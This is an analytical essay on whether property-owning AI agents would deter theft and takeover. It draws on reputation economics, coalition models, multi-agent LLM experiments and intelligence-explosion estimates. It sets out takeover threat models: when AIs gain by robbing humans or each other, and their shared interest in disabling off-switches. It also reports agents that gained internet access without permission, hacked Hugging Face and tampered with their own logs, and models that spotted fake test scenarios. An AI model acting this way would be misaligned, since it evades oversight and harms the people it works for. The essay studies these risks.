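Reputation works less well against burglars. A thief that broke into the pension fund would be unlikely to sign the break-in with its key, so investigators would have to connect the crime to an A-corp some other way. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. They point out that markets can reward good reputations only where people choose whom they deal with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car made no such choice. The pension fund did not choose to deal with the thief either. They would eventually require agents that act in public to register, and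 would penalise businesses that dealt with unregistered ones. An unregistered thief would then struggle to buy computing power, unless it found a seller that did not check registration.

A thief could also set up a new A-corp for each crime. Arbel and colleagues answer in a footnote that registration and capital would cost money, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T does not plan to steal from its customers and then disappear. The costs of a new A-corp work like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, and they deter a theft only if the thief would lose more by abandoning the old company than it gained from the theft. Start-up capital adds little to that loss if the A-corp can spend it before anyone sues, so the money would have to stay locked up, like the bonds discussed earlier.

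Human ownership also weakens the deterrent. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owners could take an A-corp's profits as dividends or close it down, although they think owners might let successful AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals. A manager that expects to lose the company next year has little reason to protect the company's reputation.

Arbel and colleagues also discuss an AI that behaves well for years and turns on humans once it is strong enough. They reply that the law could confiscate its assets, and that other A-corps, which benefit from trade and order, would have reason to stop it. This repeats the policing claim, this time with Salib and Goldstein as co-authors. To support it, they cite a well-known article about medieval trade.

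### Medieval merchants

That article is *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), by the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast. It is about how merchants at the Champagne fairs in medieval France could trust strangers from distant cities whom they might never meet again. In its model, a private judge keeps a list of merchants with unpaid judgments against them. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge a small fee to find out whether the other party is on the list. The judge awards damages for cheating only to merchants who made this enquiry.

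The judge has no bailiffs, so a merchant who loses a case pays because otherwise its name goes on the list and nobody will trade with it. If trade is worth 1 a period, the enquiry costs 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95, staying off the list is worth 0.9 × 19, or about 17, so the judge can collect damages up to that amount. The rule about enquiries gives every merchant a selfish reason to pay for the information that makes exclusion work. Milgrom, North and Weingast also consider a judge who demands bribes, and find conditions under which the fear of losing business keeps the judge honest.

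An AI market could easily copy much of this, but it wouldn't do what Arbel and colleagues need. The merchants in the model only avoid people on the list, and nobody fights anybody. That works against a cheat who wants to come back to the next fair, but an AI that was trying to take over wouldn't plan to come back.

The other famous medieval case is that of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in old Cairo. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could easily keep part of the proceeds and blame low prices. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), by the economic historian Avner Greif, argues that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, spread news of misconduct by letter, and refused to employ anyone who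 had cheated a member until he had paid compensation.

In later work, Greif explained why a merchant who had lost nothing would join in. An agent stays honest because the job pays more than he could earn elsewhere, and he would lose that extra pay by cheating. Suppose an agent could steal 10, his discount factor is 0.95, and one job in ten ends each period for unrelated reasons. An agent with a clean record can find another job at once, so by cheating he would lose this job and all future ones. Extra pay of 10/19, or 0.53 a period, is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat has only the present job to lose, because nobody else will hire him when it ends, so he would need extra pay of about 1.7 a period. Avoiding known cheats therefore saves each merchant money and requires no sacrifice for the group.

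This is the best answer so far to second-order free-riding, but whether it works depends on the kind of business. A firm that gives another agent access to its servers has a selfish reason to avoid a thief, but a firm that buys electricity from the thief and pays on delivery doesn't risk being robbed, so it gains nothing by buying elsewhere.

Historians disagree about whether the coalition existed in this form. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that the letters contain little evidence of collective exclusion, and that the Maghribi traders used courts to enforce agreements and did business with outsiders. Greif replied the same year that courts played only a marginal role in relations between merchants and their overseas agents, and that Edwards and Ogilvie had relied on unrepresentative examples. Edwards and Ogilvie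 have also disputed the account of the Champagne fairs. They argue that the rulers of Champagne provided security and courts, and that the record contains no private judges of the kind in the model.

Some of this dispute is hard to settle from letters, because an agent who stayed honest for fear of exclusion gave nobody a reason to write about excluding him. The possibility of a lawsuit can also keep people honest, so the courts could have mattered without hearing many cases. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, public courts backed the two best-known examples of trade without the state. Even if Greif is right, the traders belonged to a community that shared a religion and regularly exchanged letters, and the thefts they prevented were by agents they had chosen to employ.

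### Neighbours and strangers

*Order Without Law* (1991), by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, gives a modern example from Shasta County, California. Ranchers and their neighbours there mostly ignored the law on stray cattle, which many of them misunderstood, and followed a local norm that owners are responsible for their animals. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of favours and damage. Someone whose cattle kept straying could expect gossip, then threats, and eventually harm to the cattle, but rarely a lawsuit.

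Salib and Goldstein reply that a large economy of strangers needs formal law. They rely partly on Ellickson's own view that informal order works best in close communities. They also reject a stronger conclusion one might draw from his book, that law merely reflects cooperation that would have arisen anyway. If that were true, AIs would get property rights without legal reform. They answer that a judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law, however useful enforcing it might be.

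Reputation may work in larger groups of AI agents than of people. Gossip can reach everyone in a village because the village is small, but software could search the records of a million firms before each purchase. It would be harder to keep an AI agent from changing its identity than a rancher, who still has the same face and the same land the year after he lets his cattle stray. If AI agents had reliable identities, their economy might support informal order on a much larger scale than Shasta County, at least for disputes as small as a trampled fence. Reliable identities would probably need a register with penalties for lying to it, so the informal order would still depend on law.

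### Reputation among language-model agents

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Ren, Fu and colleagues tested a reputation system on twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini. They told some agents to favour the common good and others to favour themselves. After each encounter, an agent assessed its partner and its own standing in writing, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also pass on gossip, and it decided whether to keep dealing with that partner.

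The agents played three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the critical discount factor is again 1/2. In the second, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving scheme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, who could break the agreement on how to share the returns. The table shows the rate of cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

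| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off the defectors. Gossip added little, perhaps because twenty agents meet often enough to judge one another directly. In the energy game, about 90 per cent of the gossip was praise, which does little to identify defectors. The system also made agents reflect on their own reputations after every encounter, which alone may have encouraged them to cooperate, so the results don't show how much of the cooperation came from fear of exclusion.

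In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test, in which they told every agent to pursue its own interest and no pair of agents met twice. In each round, one agent could give up an amount *c* so that another gained a larger amount *b*, and the recipient could then publish a comment about the donor. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, so a donor could expect to receive *b* in the next round if its reputation stayed good. Cooperation can last if that benefit, discounted by a factor *d*, is at least *c*, which means *d* ≥ *c*/*b*. If the agents know which round is last, none of them has a reason to give in that round. A good reputation is then worth nothing in the round before, so they have no reason to give in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

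The four reasoning models behaved much as this theory predicts. In a game with no fixed end, they never cooperated without gossip, but cooperated between 69 and 100 per cent of the time with it. They cooperated more when the discount factor was higher, and mostly refused when they knew when the game would end, even with gossip. Some of the ordinary chat models cooperated even when it wasn't in their interest.

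Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models contributed less to a common pot than other models did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, not inherently less cooperative. That sensitivity helps deter small breaches but not large thefts, because an agent that stays honest for the sake of future trade has no reason to do so when a theft is worth more than that trade. An AI that knows when it will be replaced also has less future trade to lose as that date approaches.

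Zhu and colleagues then added cheating agents. When one agent always defected and said nothing, the others helped it less and less as bad reports accumulated. When two attackers praised each other and spread lies about everyone else, agents running on most of the models still earned more than the attackers, partly by checking the gossip against their own experience. But the attackers couldn't change their names or make new copies of themselves. The main games were also short, and the scores imply that each agent had only four chances to give, although it believed the game would continue indefinitely.

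Other results are less encouraging. Reputation scores ranked sixth of the eight arrangements in Ng and Shen's market. On the CoopEval benchmark, cooperation fell when agents' partners varied. Wei and colleagues found that language models became more inclined to punish when they had more information about the people in a group, but didn't consistently follow the rule that keeps group cooperation stable.

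In Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma and Zhu and colleagues' giving game, an agent that cheated could gain only a little each round. A more demanding test would offer one agent, late in a long game, the chance to take everything the others had saved. If the reasoning models kept following their incentives, the agent would take the others' savings.

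## Whether owners would join the defector, or lose to it

A firm that could help punish the thief could also help it steal. Suppose the thief, having robbed the pension fund, invites some of the forty-nine firms to help rob the rest. Each invited firm then has to weigh its share of the loot against the risk that its new partners will rob it next.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, analysed this kind of choice in societies whose institutions can't enforce political promises. AI agents that own property would be in much the same position if the courts could no longer restrain the strongest of them.

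### Who can safely rob whom

Each agent in the model has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else and divide all the property among its members in proportion to their power. But some of the winners may then have more than half of the remaining power, and can expel the others in turn. An agent that looks ahead will therefore join only a self-enforcing coalition, which is a group that is strong enough to rule and has no subgroup that could safely turn on the rest.

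Suppose three AI owners, Three, Four and Five, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two together have more than half of the total power of 12, so they could rob the third. But if Three and Four rob Five, Four then has more than half of the remaining 7 and can take everything from Three. Three expects this and refuses to join. In every other pair, the weaker member refuses for the same reason, so nobody gets robbed.

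If there is another owner, Ten, with a power of 10, then Three, Four and Five have 12 of the 22 between them and can expel it. Afterwards they are as safe from one another as before, and Three's share of all property rises from 14 to 25 per cent. Ten can't save itself by offering one or two of them a better deal, because it would have more than half the power in any such group and could rob its allies next.

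If a small owner with a power of 0.5 replaces Ten, the same three owners have 12 of the 12.5, so they can expel the small owner and again be safe. The small owner can't find protectors either. It could defeat Five with the help of Three and Four, but Four would then have 4 of the remaining 7.5 and could take everything, so Three won't agree.

In both cases, the three survivors would worry if one of them were removed, but removing the fourth owner doesn't endanger them. Assadi's fear of being next protects an owner only if its removal would worry the others. This sometimes helps weak owners, as the last two rows of the table show.

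| Powers | Who gets expelled | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Nobody | In any pair, the stronger would rob the weaker |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 10 | The other three can win and are safe together |
| 0.5, 3, 4, 5 | The 0.5 | The other three can win and are safe together |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | The 5 | The other three can win, are safe together, and get larger shares than in any stronger group |
| 2, 3, 6, 10 | Nobody | In every group that could win, one member could then rob its partners |

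In the last row, the owner with a power of 2 is safe because the owners with 3 and 6 need it. Without it, the strongest owner would have 10 of the remaining 19 and could rob them both. A small change in the strongest owner's power would end this protection. If it fell below 9, the others could safely expel the weakest, and if it rose above 11, the strongest could take everything by itself.

By the same reasoning, if owners have nearly but not exactly equal power, the self-enforcing groups are those with 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 members, and so on. Seven owners are safe together because it takes at least four to expel anyone, and a group of four, five or six would keep shrinking until only three were left. Among fifty such firms, 31 could therefore rob the other 19 and then stop. Each of the 31 would raise its share of the market's wealth from 2 to 3.2 per cent.

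Fifty real firms don't behave like this, partly because courts and police would intervene. In the model they can't, so a firm that objects to what happened to the pension fund might still do better as one of the thief's thirty accomplices than as one of the nineteen victims.

### When robbery destroys wealth

The model assumes that agents know one another's power, can't make binding promises, and lose nothing when they expropriate someone. Assadi's argument depends on the third assumption being false, since it holds that expropriation frightens everyone into producing less.

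Suppose wealth is distributed in the same way as power, and each robbery destroys a fraction of all wealth. The robbers gain only if that fraction is smaller than the victim's share. Robbing Ten, who has 45 per cent of the wealth, is profitable unless it destroys more than 45 per cent. Robbing the small owner, who has 4 per cent, is unprofitable if it destroys more than 4 per cent. The 19 firms would be safe if robbing them destroyed more than 38 per cent. Alaska, like the small owner, is safe because its share is small, at under 1 per cent.

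Lost output therefore gives the most protection to owners with little to take, and much less to owners that are rich and weak. If the small owner had the same power of 0.5 but held 40 per cent of the wealth, the others would lose by robbing it only if the robbery destroyed more than 40 per cent.

A loss of output can even make robbery more likely. Consider a small owner with a power of 1 and two large ones with 10 and 10.5. If robbery destroys nothing, all three are safe. The small owner could join either large one against the other, but it refuses because its partner would rob it afterwards. Now suppose each robbery destroys 20 per cent of all wealth. The small owner can safely help the owner with 10 rob the owner with 10.5. Afterwards, the small owner holds only a ninth to an eleventh of the remaining wealth, depending on how they split it. Robbing it would destroy a fifth of that wealth,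 so its partner would lose more than it gained. Under the model's proportional split, the small owner's holding grows from 4.7 to 7.3 per cent of the original total.

The cost of robbery deters small thefts more than large ones, so an accomplice that knows it owns too little to be worth robbing has less to fear from its partners. Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin's stricter voting rule similarly made it safe for two small owners to agree to rob a third owner.

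The other assumptions matter too. If Five secretly has a power of 7.5, it can take everything from Three and Four, who think they are safe. Hidden strength can also deter an attack, since robbers can't be sure of winning. The loot may also add to the robbers' power, especially if it consists of servers. If Three, Four and Five divide Ten's power in proportion to their own, the balance between them stays the same. But if Five gets all of it, Five has 15 against their combined 7, so before they attack, the robbers have to agree on who gets the servers.

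### What a fight would cost

In the model, the stronger side wins without a fight. Salib and Goldstein instead give the example of a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 per cent of the original resources on average by fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

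Some peaceful bargain is therefore available, but the existing division of property may not be one. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 72 per cent of the resources to it and 8 per cent to the other. The stronger side will fight, or threaten to, unless it already has at least 72 per cent. An AI that owned 5 per cent of the resources would do better to fight if its chance of winning were above 6.25 per cent.

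Salib and Goldstein add that war also destroys the gains from future trade. If peace would double the value of the AI's 5 per cent, war would be the better choice only if its chance of winning exceeded 12.5 per cent. That is still a low threshold for an AI that owns little and cares only about its average return.

The damage a fight would cause can also protect a thief. Suppose a theft gives the thief 10 per cent of all resources, and taking them back by force would destroy 20 per cent. The honest firms might prefer to let the thief keep most of the loot if it promises to stop. Fighting makes sense only if it deters enough later thefts, and each firm would prefer the others to bear the losses.

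The AI's power also matters, and Salib and Goldstein think rights make a difference only when that power is moderate. A moderate-power AI is roughly as capable as a human, give or take a wide margin, so it has some chance of winning a fight with humanity but would risk a lot by starting one. A low-power AI gains nothing by attacking, because humans can reliably control it however much its goals differ from theirs. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity, so it would lose nothing by attacking.

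An AI counts as having high power only if it is confident of winning with few losses, even if the losing side destroys its own resources, as retreating armies have burned their crops. Humans could make this standard harder to meet by building an emergency device that would cripple the production of advanced chips, since losing those chips might hurt AIs far more than people. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also help, because it would keep an attack risky.

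A device like that could give AIs that own property a reason to police one another, although Salib and Goldstein don't propose it for this purpose. If one AI's attempted takeover would cut off the supply of chips to all of them, each would want to stop the attempt early. But they would also share an interest in disabling the device.

In disputes among AIs, the strongest agent's power matters relative to the combined power of all the others. An agent less powerful than humanity could still dominate a market of weaker AIs. An AI that no human could control might have to obey the law if several others of similar strength were willing to enforce it.

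### Several AIs acting as one

*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions whether there would be several separate AIs. A breakthrough might put one AI far enough ahead to control the world. Several AIs might build a single successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses from competing. The supplement says it is hard to predict whether a single AI will become dominant, but it considers a plan that depends on several AIs struggling to coordinate weak from the start.

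The supplement uses "a single AI" to mean any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself. Fifty firms that didn't seriously compete with each other would therefore be one owner, like Salib and Goldstein's coordinating copies, and that owner would have no use for property law among its parts.

Merging would upset the balance between Three, Four and Five. Three refuses to rob Five because Four would then rob Three. If Three and Four merge, that danger disappears, and the new agent has 7 of the 12 and can expel Five. Building a joint successor would have the same effect if each partner could be sure that the successor would serve both their goals.

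The supplement also suggests that AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for trustworthiness, or redesign themselves to make their trustworthiness visible. If Three could verify that Four would keep a promise, the two could rob Five without merging. Five would try to make its own deal with one of them first. All three could use the same technology to guarantee one another's property, but under the model's division of the loot, some pair would gain by robbing the third instead unless the robbery destroyed more than 42 per cent of all wealth. Better ways of making promises therefore don't necessarily make owners safer, because AIs may gain most by using them to agree on a robbery.

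Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to coordinate this well. Even perfectly rational agents can fail to reach a bargain, because they may be unable to bind their future selves or to prove how capable they are without giving away a strategic advantage. Some people think AIs could solve both problems by showing each other their source code, but Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that sharing weights may offer little advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned.

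Assadi takes more seriously a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. But one party could secretly build in a back door, and a less sophisticated party might not be able to inspect the design. Three would have to be as good at finding back doors as Four was at hiding them.

Sekatskaya describes research by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that decoded part of the internal processing of Anthropic's Claude models and found that the models identified test scenarios as fake before writing anything. An AI with access to a partner's weights might similarly catch it planning a betrayal. But a partner with no such plan today could form one next year, and sharing weights means handing over a complete copy of oneself, which few agents would want to give a potential enemy.

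Current agents can coordinate without any of this technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident involving about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, each of which was supposed to do cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

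This incident is more worrying than Zarov and colleagues' fictional scenarios, in which no agent joined a cyberattack. But the OpenAI agents shared a developer and had similar tasks, so they had little reason to compete with one another. They also owned nothing, and Assadi could fairly say that agents with property to lose might have behaved differently. The incident shows that agents can join forces quickly when their tasks have compatible goals, but not whether they would keep cooperating while dividing something valuable.

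### How likely is a sudden lead?

Assadi's argument requires several AIs of comparable strength, so it depends on how likely one AI is to get far ahead of the rest. The usual scenario for this is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors' software, and those successors improve the next generation even faster, on a fixed stock of chips.

Whether this happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, then each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last when *r* is 1. The table shows what happens at other values of *r*.

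| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter |

In an essay last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance that *r* had recently been above 1 at perhaps 50 per cent, but the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent. The second estimate is lower because past progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. An explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to generate all their own data. Assadi points out that this is possible in chess but not in geography, where you can't discover new facts while sitting in a room.

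Evidence from later in 2026 makes these odds look too low. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else held progress back, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Those estimates are shaky because the plausible range includes values below 1 and researchers have only poor measures of the effort that went into past progress, according to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A shortage of chips could also stop an explosion even if *r* is high. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Data may be less of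 an obstacle than Assadi suggests, at least for AI research itself, because AI agents can try a change, measure the result and learn from it without waiting for the outside world.

A further obstacle is work that only humans can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI increases research capacity, by getting more from the same chips and by shrinking the share of tasks that still need people. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast capacity grows. If a 1 per cent improvement in AI adds 1 per cent to effective computing power but eases the human bottleneck by only 0.4 per cent, research capacity grows by 0.4 per cent. That growth, after a deduction for duplicated work, must still outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

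According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 1 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. This rapid increase weakens Assadi's case for a gradual takeoff, which relied partly on the claim that AI could not replace even junior programmers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also assessed whether AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment, and the published version omits the evidence that METR found most useful.

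*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI must have sped up the research work itself far more than twofold, because it doesn't directly supply more chips or data. But the finding doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, which is the case that matters for Assadi's estimate. Chan and colleagues, writing before the assessment came out, thought AI's contribution hadn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but was probably getting close.

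Opinions still differ widely. Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In November, Patel (2026) described in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* moving within months from expecting superintelligence to be most of a decade away to expecting it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

Assadi's figure implies that limits on chips and data would prevent an explosion 80 to 90 per cent of the time even if *r* were above 1. That is hard to justify when the evidence on chips is mixed. Someone who put the chance of a high enough *r* at 70 per cent, and the chance that chips and data would suffice at 50 per cent, would arrive at a 35 per cent chance of an explosion. That 50 per cent is little more than a guess, as is Assadi's 80 to 90 per cent.

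### Could AI enforcers keep up?

An explosion could leave more than one AI, because several developers might speed up together or others might copy the leader's methods. But faster progress makes any lead more valuable. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, an AI that is still three months ahead of its rivals is ahead by two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a model that starts when AI can do all AI research. It roughly estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that at least ten years would.

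Sekatskaya's mutual policing needs enforcers that can match a rogue AI, but many AIs of different designs won't necessarily be equally capable. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outperform the others, and that an intelligence explosion could produce such an actor. They also note that the spread of technology could help prevent this.

Enforcers can together defeat a thief who is stronger than any one of them. Three, Four and Five have a combined power of 12, so they can defeat Ten if they act before its power passes 12. If Ten doubles its power every six months while theirs stays the same, they have about seven weeks. If it doubles every month, they have eight days. They have longer if they are growing too, and no deadline if they grow as fast as Ten does. So a small difference in skill matters less than a persistent difference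 in the rate of growth, especially if the enforcers take weeks to agree on who should pay.

Matching the thief's intelligence may also not be enough where attacking is easier than defending. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace in cybersecurity, since AI can speed up both. In biology, however, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient, even if AI helps design both. The thief that broke into the pension fund's servers is therefore an easier opponent than one that threatens to release a virus unless the other firms leave it alone.

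Laws meant to keep AIs from becoming too powerful could further disadvantage the enforcers. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence. The penalty would depend on how much a violation moved the AI towards high power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Honest firms would obey these rules, but a thief planning a takeover would break them if it thought it could avoid detection. Honest firms would fall further behind the longer the thief went undetected.

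Governments could license some AIs to become stronger so that they can enforce the law, with humans approving each improvement. But the enforcers would be short of time, and waiting for approval would delay them. The licensed AIs would also become the strongest legal agents in the market. If one of them then had more than half of all the power, it could rob the rest without help.

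## Whose property would be protected

The forty-nine firms could punish thieves, pay their dues and refuse bribes, and still leave the retired teachers with nothing if they agreed that taking from a pension fund doesn't count as theft. In the coalition model, the weakest owner was safe only when stronger owners needed it. Legal rules might protect the weak more reliably, but only if the firms had a reason to apply those rules to humans as well as to one another.

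### A shared judgement of what counts as theft

People can't punish an act together unless they agree that it was wrong. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) model legal order around this problem, with no police and no court that can enforce a judgment. One seller supplies two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering something worse than it promised, and the buyers can respond only by not buying for a period.

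Suppose a seller has two buyers and charges each 100, a proper delivery costs the seller 60, and the discount factor is 0.95. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 60. If only the victim boycotts, the seller loses next period's profit of 40, which is worth 38 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 76, which is more than it saved by cheating. Deterring the seller therefore requires the other buyer to join the boycott, even though it has lost nothing.

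That buyer has to know when to help. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer has its own view of what the seller owes it, and that others can't work out this view. A buyer that keeps almost no stock may consider a two-day delay a serious breach, while the other buyer would hardly notice it. If each buyer boycotted whenever it felt wronged, the other wouldn't know when to join in and the seller wouldn't know what to avoid. So their model includes an institution, such as a court or village elders, that only announces which deliveries are wrongful and can't punish anyone.

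A buyer will join a boycott over someone else's delivery if the same rules protect its own deliveries often enough. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to each buyer, and a seller that feared no boycott would spoil one delivery in twenty. Boycotting for a period then costs a buyer 42.5 in expected profit. If every spoiled delivery broke the rules, deterrence would save the buyer 7.5 a period from then on, which is worth 142.5 today. The buyer should therefore join if the rules cover at least 30 per cent of the spoiled deliveries it expects to receive. If the seller would spoil only one delivery in fifty, the rules would have to cover 82 per cent.

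Neither buyer can leave the punishing to the other, because a boycott fails unless both take part. If one buyer stays out, it shows that the rules no longer serve it, the other buyer gives up on joint boycotts, and the seller can then cheat both. With fifty buyers, one absence would rarely matter, so second-order free-riding would return.

Many features that philosophers associate with the rule of law follow from this model. The rules have to be general, stable, public and clear, because buyers must be able to predict how they will apply later. They also have to protect everyone whose help is needed for punishment, but they don't have to protect anyone else. Hadfield and Weingast imagine two elite buyers and one peasant. If a boycott by the elite buyers is enough to deter the seller, the rules can treat a delivery as wrongful only when the victim belongs to the elite. If the seller might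 depend on any two of the three buyers in the next period, the rules have to protect the peasant too.

By this reasoning, AI owners would extend their rules to humans if they needed human help to punish one another. Even then, the rules could protect humans less than they protected AIs, since the model requires everyone to get some protection but not an equal amount.

The book chapter *The logic of commitment* is more optimistic. It argues that the rule of law should last longer when the law applies more equally, because more people then have a reason to defend it. This would help humans as long as their defence still made a difference.

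Humans would also have the advantage that the law already protects their property. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) admit in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that they don't yet know how to build a legal order where none exists. AI owners might also find it hard to build one. They could instead join the existing legal order, which already treats robbing a pension fund as theft.

### A ruler who robs one group at a time

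A ruler can exploit people's unwillingness to defend each other. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens that is hard to solve because they differ from each other. In the basic version, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power, so the ruler can rob one group and buy off the other with part of the proceeds.

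Suppose groups A and B have 10 units of property each, and the ruler takes 4 from B and gives 1 of them to A. A group that resists loses 1 unit, and resistance prevents the robbery only if both groups resist. A ends up with 11 if it doesn't resist and 9 if it joins B in resisting, so A wouldn't resist if this happened only once.

Suppose the ruler can try this every year, and that if A abandons B once, neither group will ever help the other again. If the ruler is equally likely to rob either group, A would then lose 4 in half of all years and gain 1 in the other half, an average loss of 1.5 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, these losses add up to 28.5, far more than the 2 that A saves by staying quiet. But if the ruler always robs B, A gains 1 every year and never has a reason to help. A should help only if its own chance of being the victim is at least 22 per cent. Without the bribe,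 a chance of a little over 1 per cent would be enough.

The two groups can make resistance easier by agreeing in advance on limits that both will defend, such as in a constitution or a pact between their leaders. Weingast applies this to England's Glorious Revolution. In the 1680s many Tories went along with the Crown's attacks on their rivals, the Whigs, and the two parties united only after James II turned on the Tories too. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things that no king could lawfully do, which made the next violation easier for both parties to recognise. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, notes that constitutions often come out of crises.

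The Tories learned that they could be the next victims. An AI firm that sees someone rob humans can be certain that it will never be a human, so it has reason to fear the thief only if it thinks the thief might also rob AI firms.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known human rights laws can restrain a government by affecting what its administrators expect of one another when it asks them to violate rights. An official who expects colleagues to refuse may find it easier to refuse too. An AI planning a large theft might need other agents to move the money and run the stolen servers. A famous rule against robbing humans could make each of those agents expect the others to refuse, but it would do little to stop an AI that used copies of itself.

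### Hens, mice and ice-cream sellers

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to leave humans out of any property system they create. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they compare an AI that takes from humans to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who saw him would think he was a thief. Two AIs could likewise respect each other's property while taking whatever humans owned. If humans couldn't resist much, the AIs would have no need to agree that humans owned most of the Earth's resources.

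This comparison leaves out that the farmer owns the eggs under a rule his neighbours already accept. Humans already own property under the law that AIs would be joining, so the first AI to rob a pension fund would be more like a man taking eggs from his neighbour's barn. The AIs would have to drop the existing rule and settle on another, and the first to act would risk finding that the others hadn't agreed.

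Yudkowsky and Soares think the existing rule would be unstable anyway. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict when or how this arrangement would collapse, but the humans would end up with almost all the power.

Unlike mice, though, humans can read a contract and notice that someone has cheated them. Even people who can't do these things, such as small children and adults with advanced dementia, often own property safely with the help of guardians. But other people protect them partly out of affection, and partly because every adult was once a child and may one day have dementia. AIs might not feel that affection, and they will never be in a human's position.

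Assadi replies that a division between AIs and humans is only one of many possible divisions. The essay considers three arrangements that could replace existing property rights. Rights might belong only to a single superintelligent AI, only to agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or to all AIs simply because they are AIs. If AIs vary widely in their skill at coordination, it will be hard to say which ones belong in the second group. Assadi also sees no reason why the world should split into AIs and humans, as in the third arrangement, when it could split into coalitions that each contain both. Most natural divisions between people don't lead to war, and wars of extermination usually need an irrational ideology or a threat that someone feels bound to carry out.

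Some of these divisions would threaten an AI more than others. If only the most capable agents had property rights, every AI would risk losing its rights when newer models overtook it. It would then have good reason to defend a rule that protects owners who have fallen behind, which would also benefit humans. A division between AIs and humans doesn't pose this risk to an AI, because an outdated AI is still an AI. It is also easy to tell which owners are AIs, especially if the law gives them a separate legal status.

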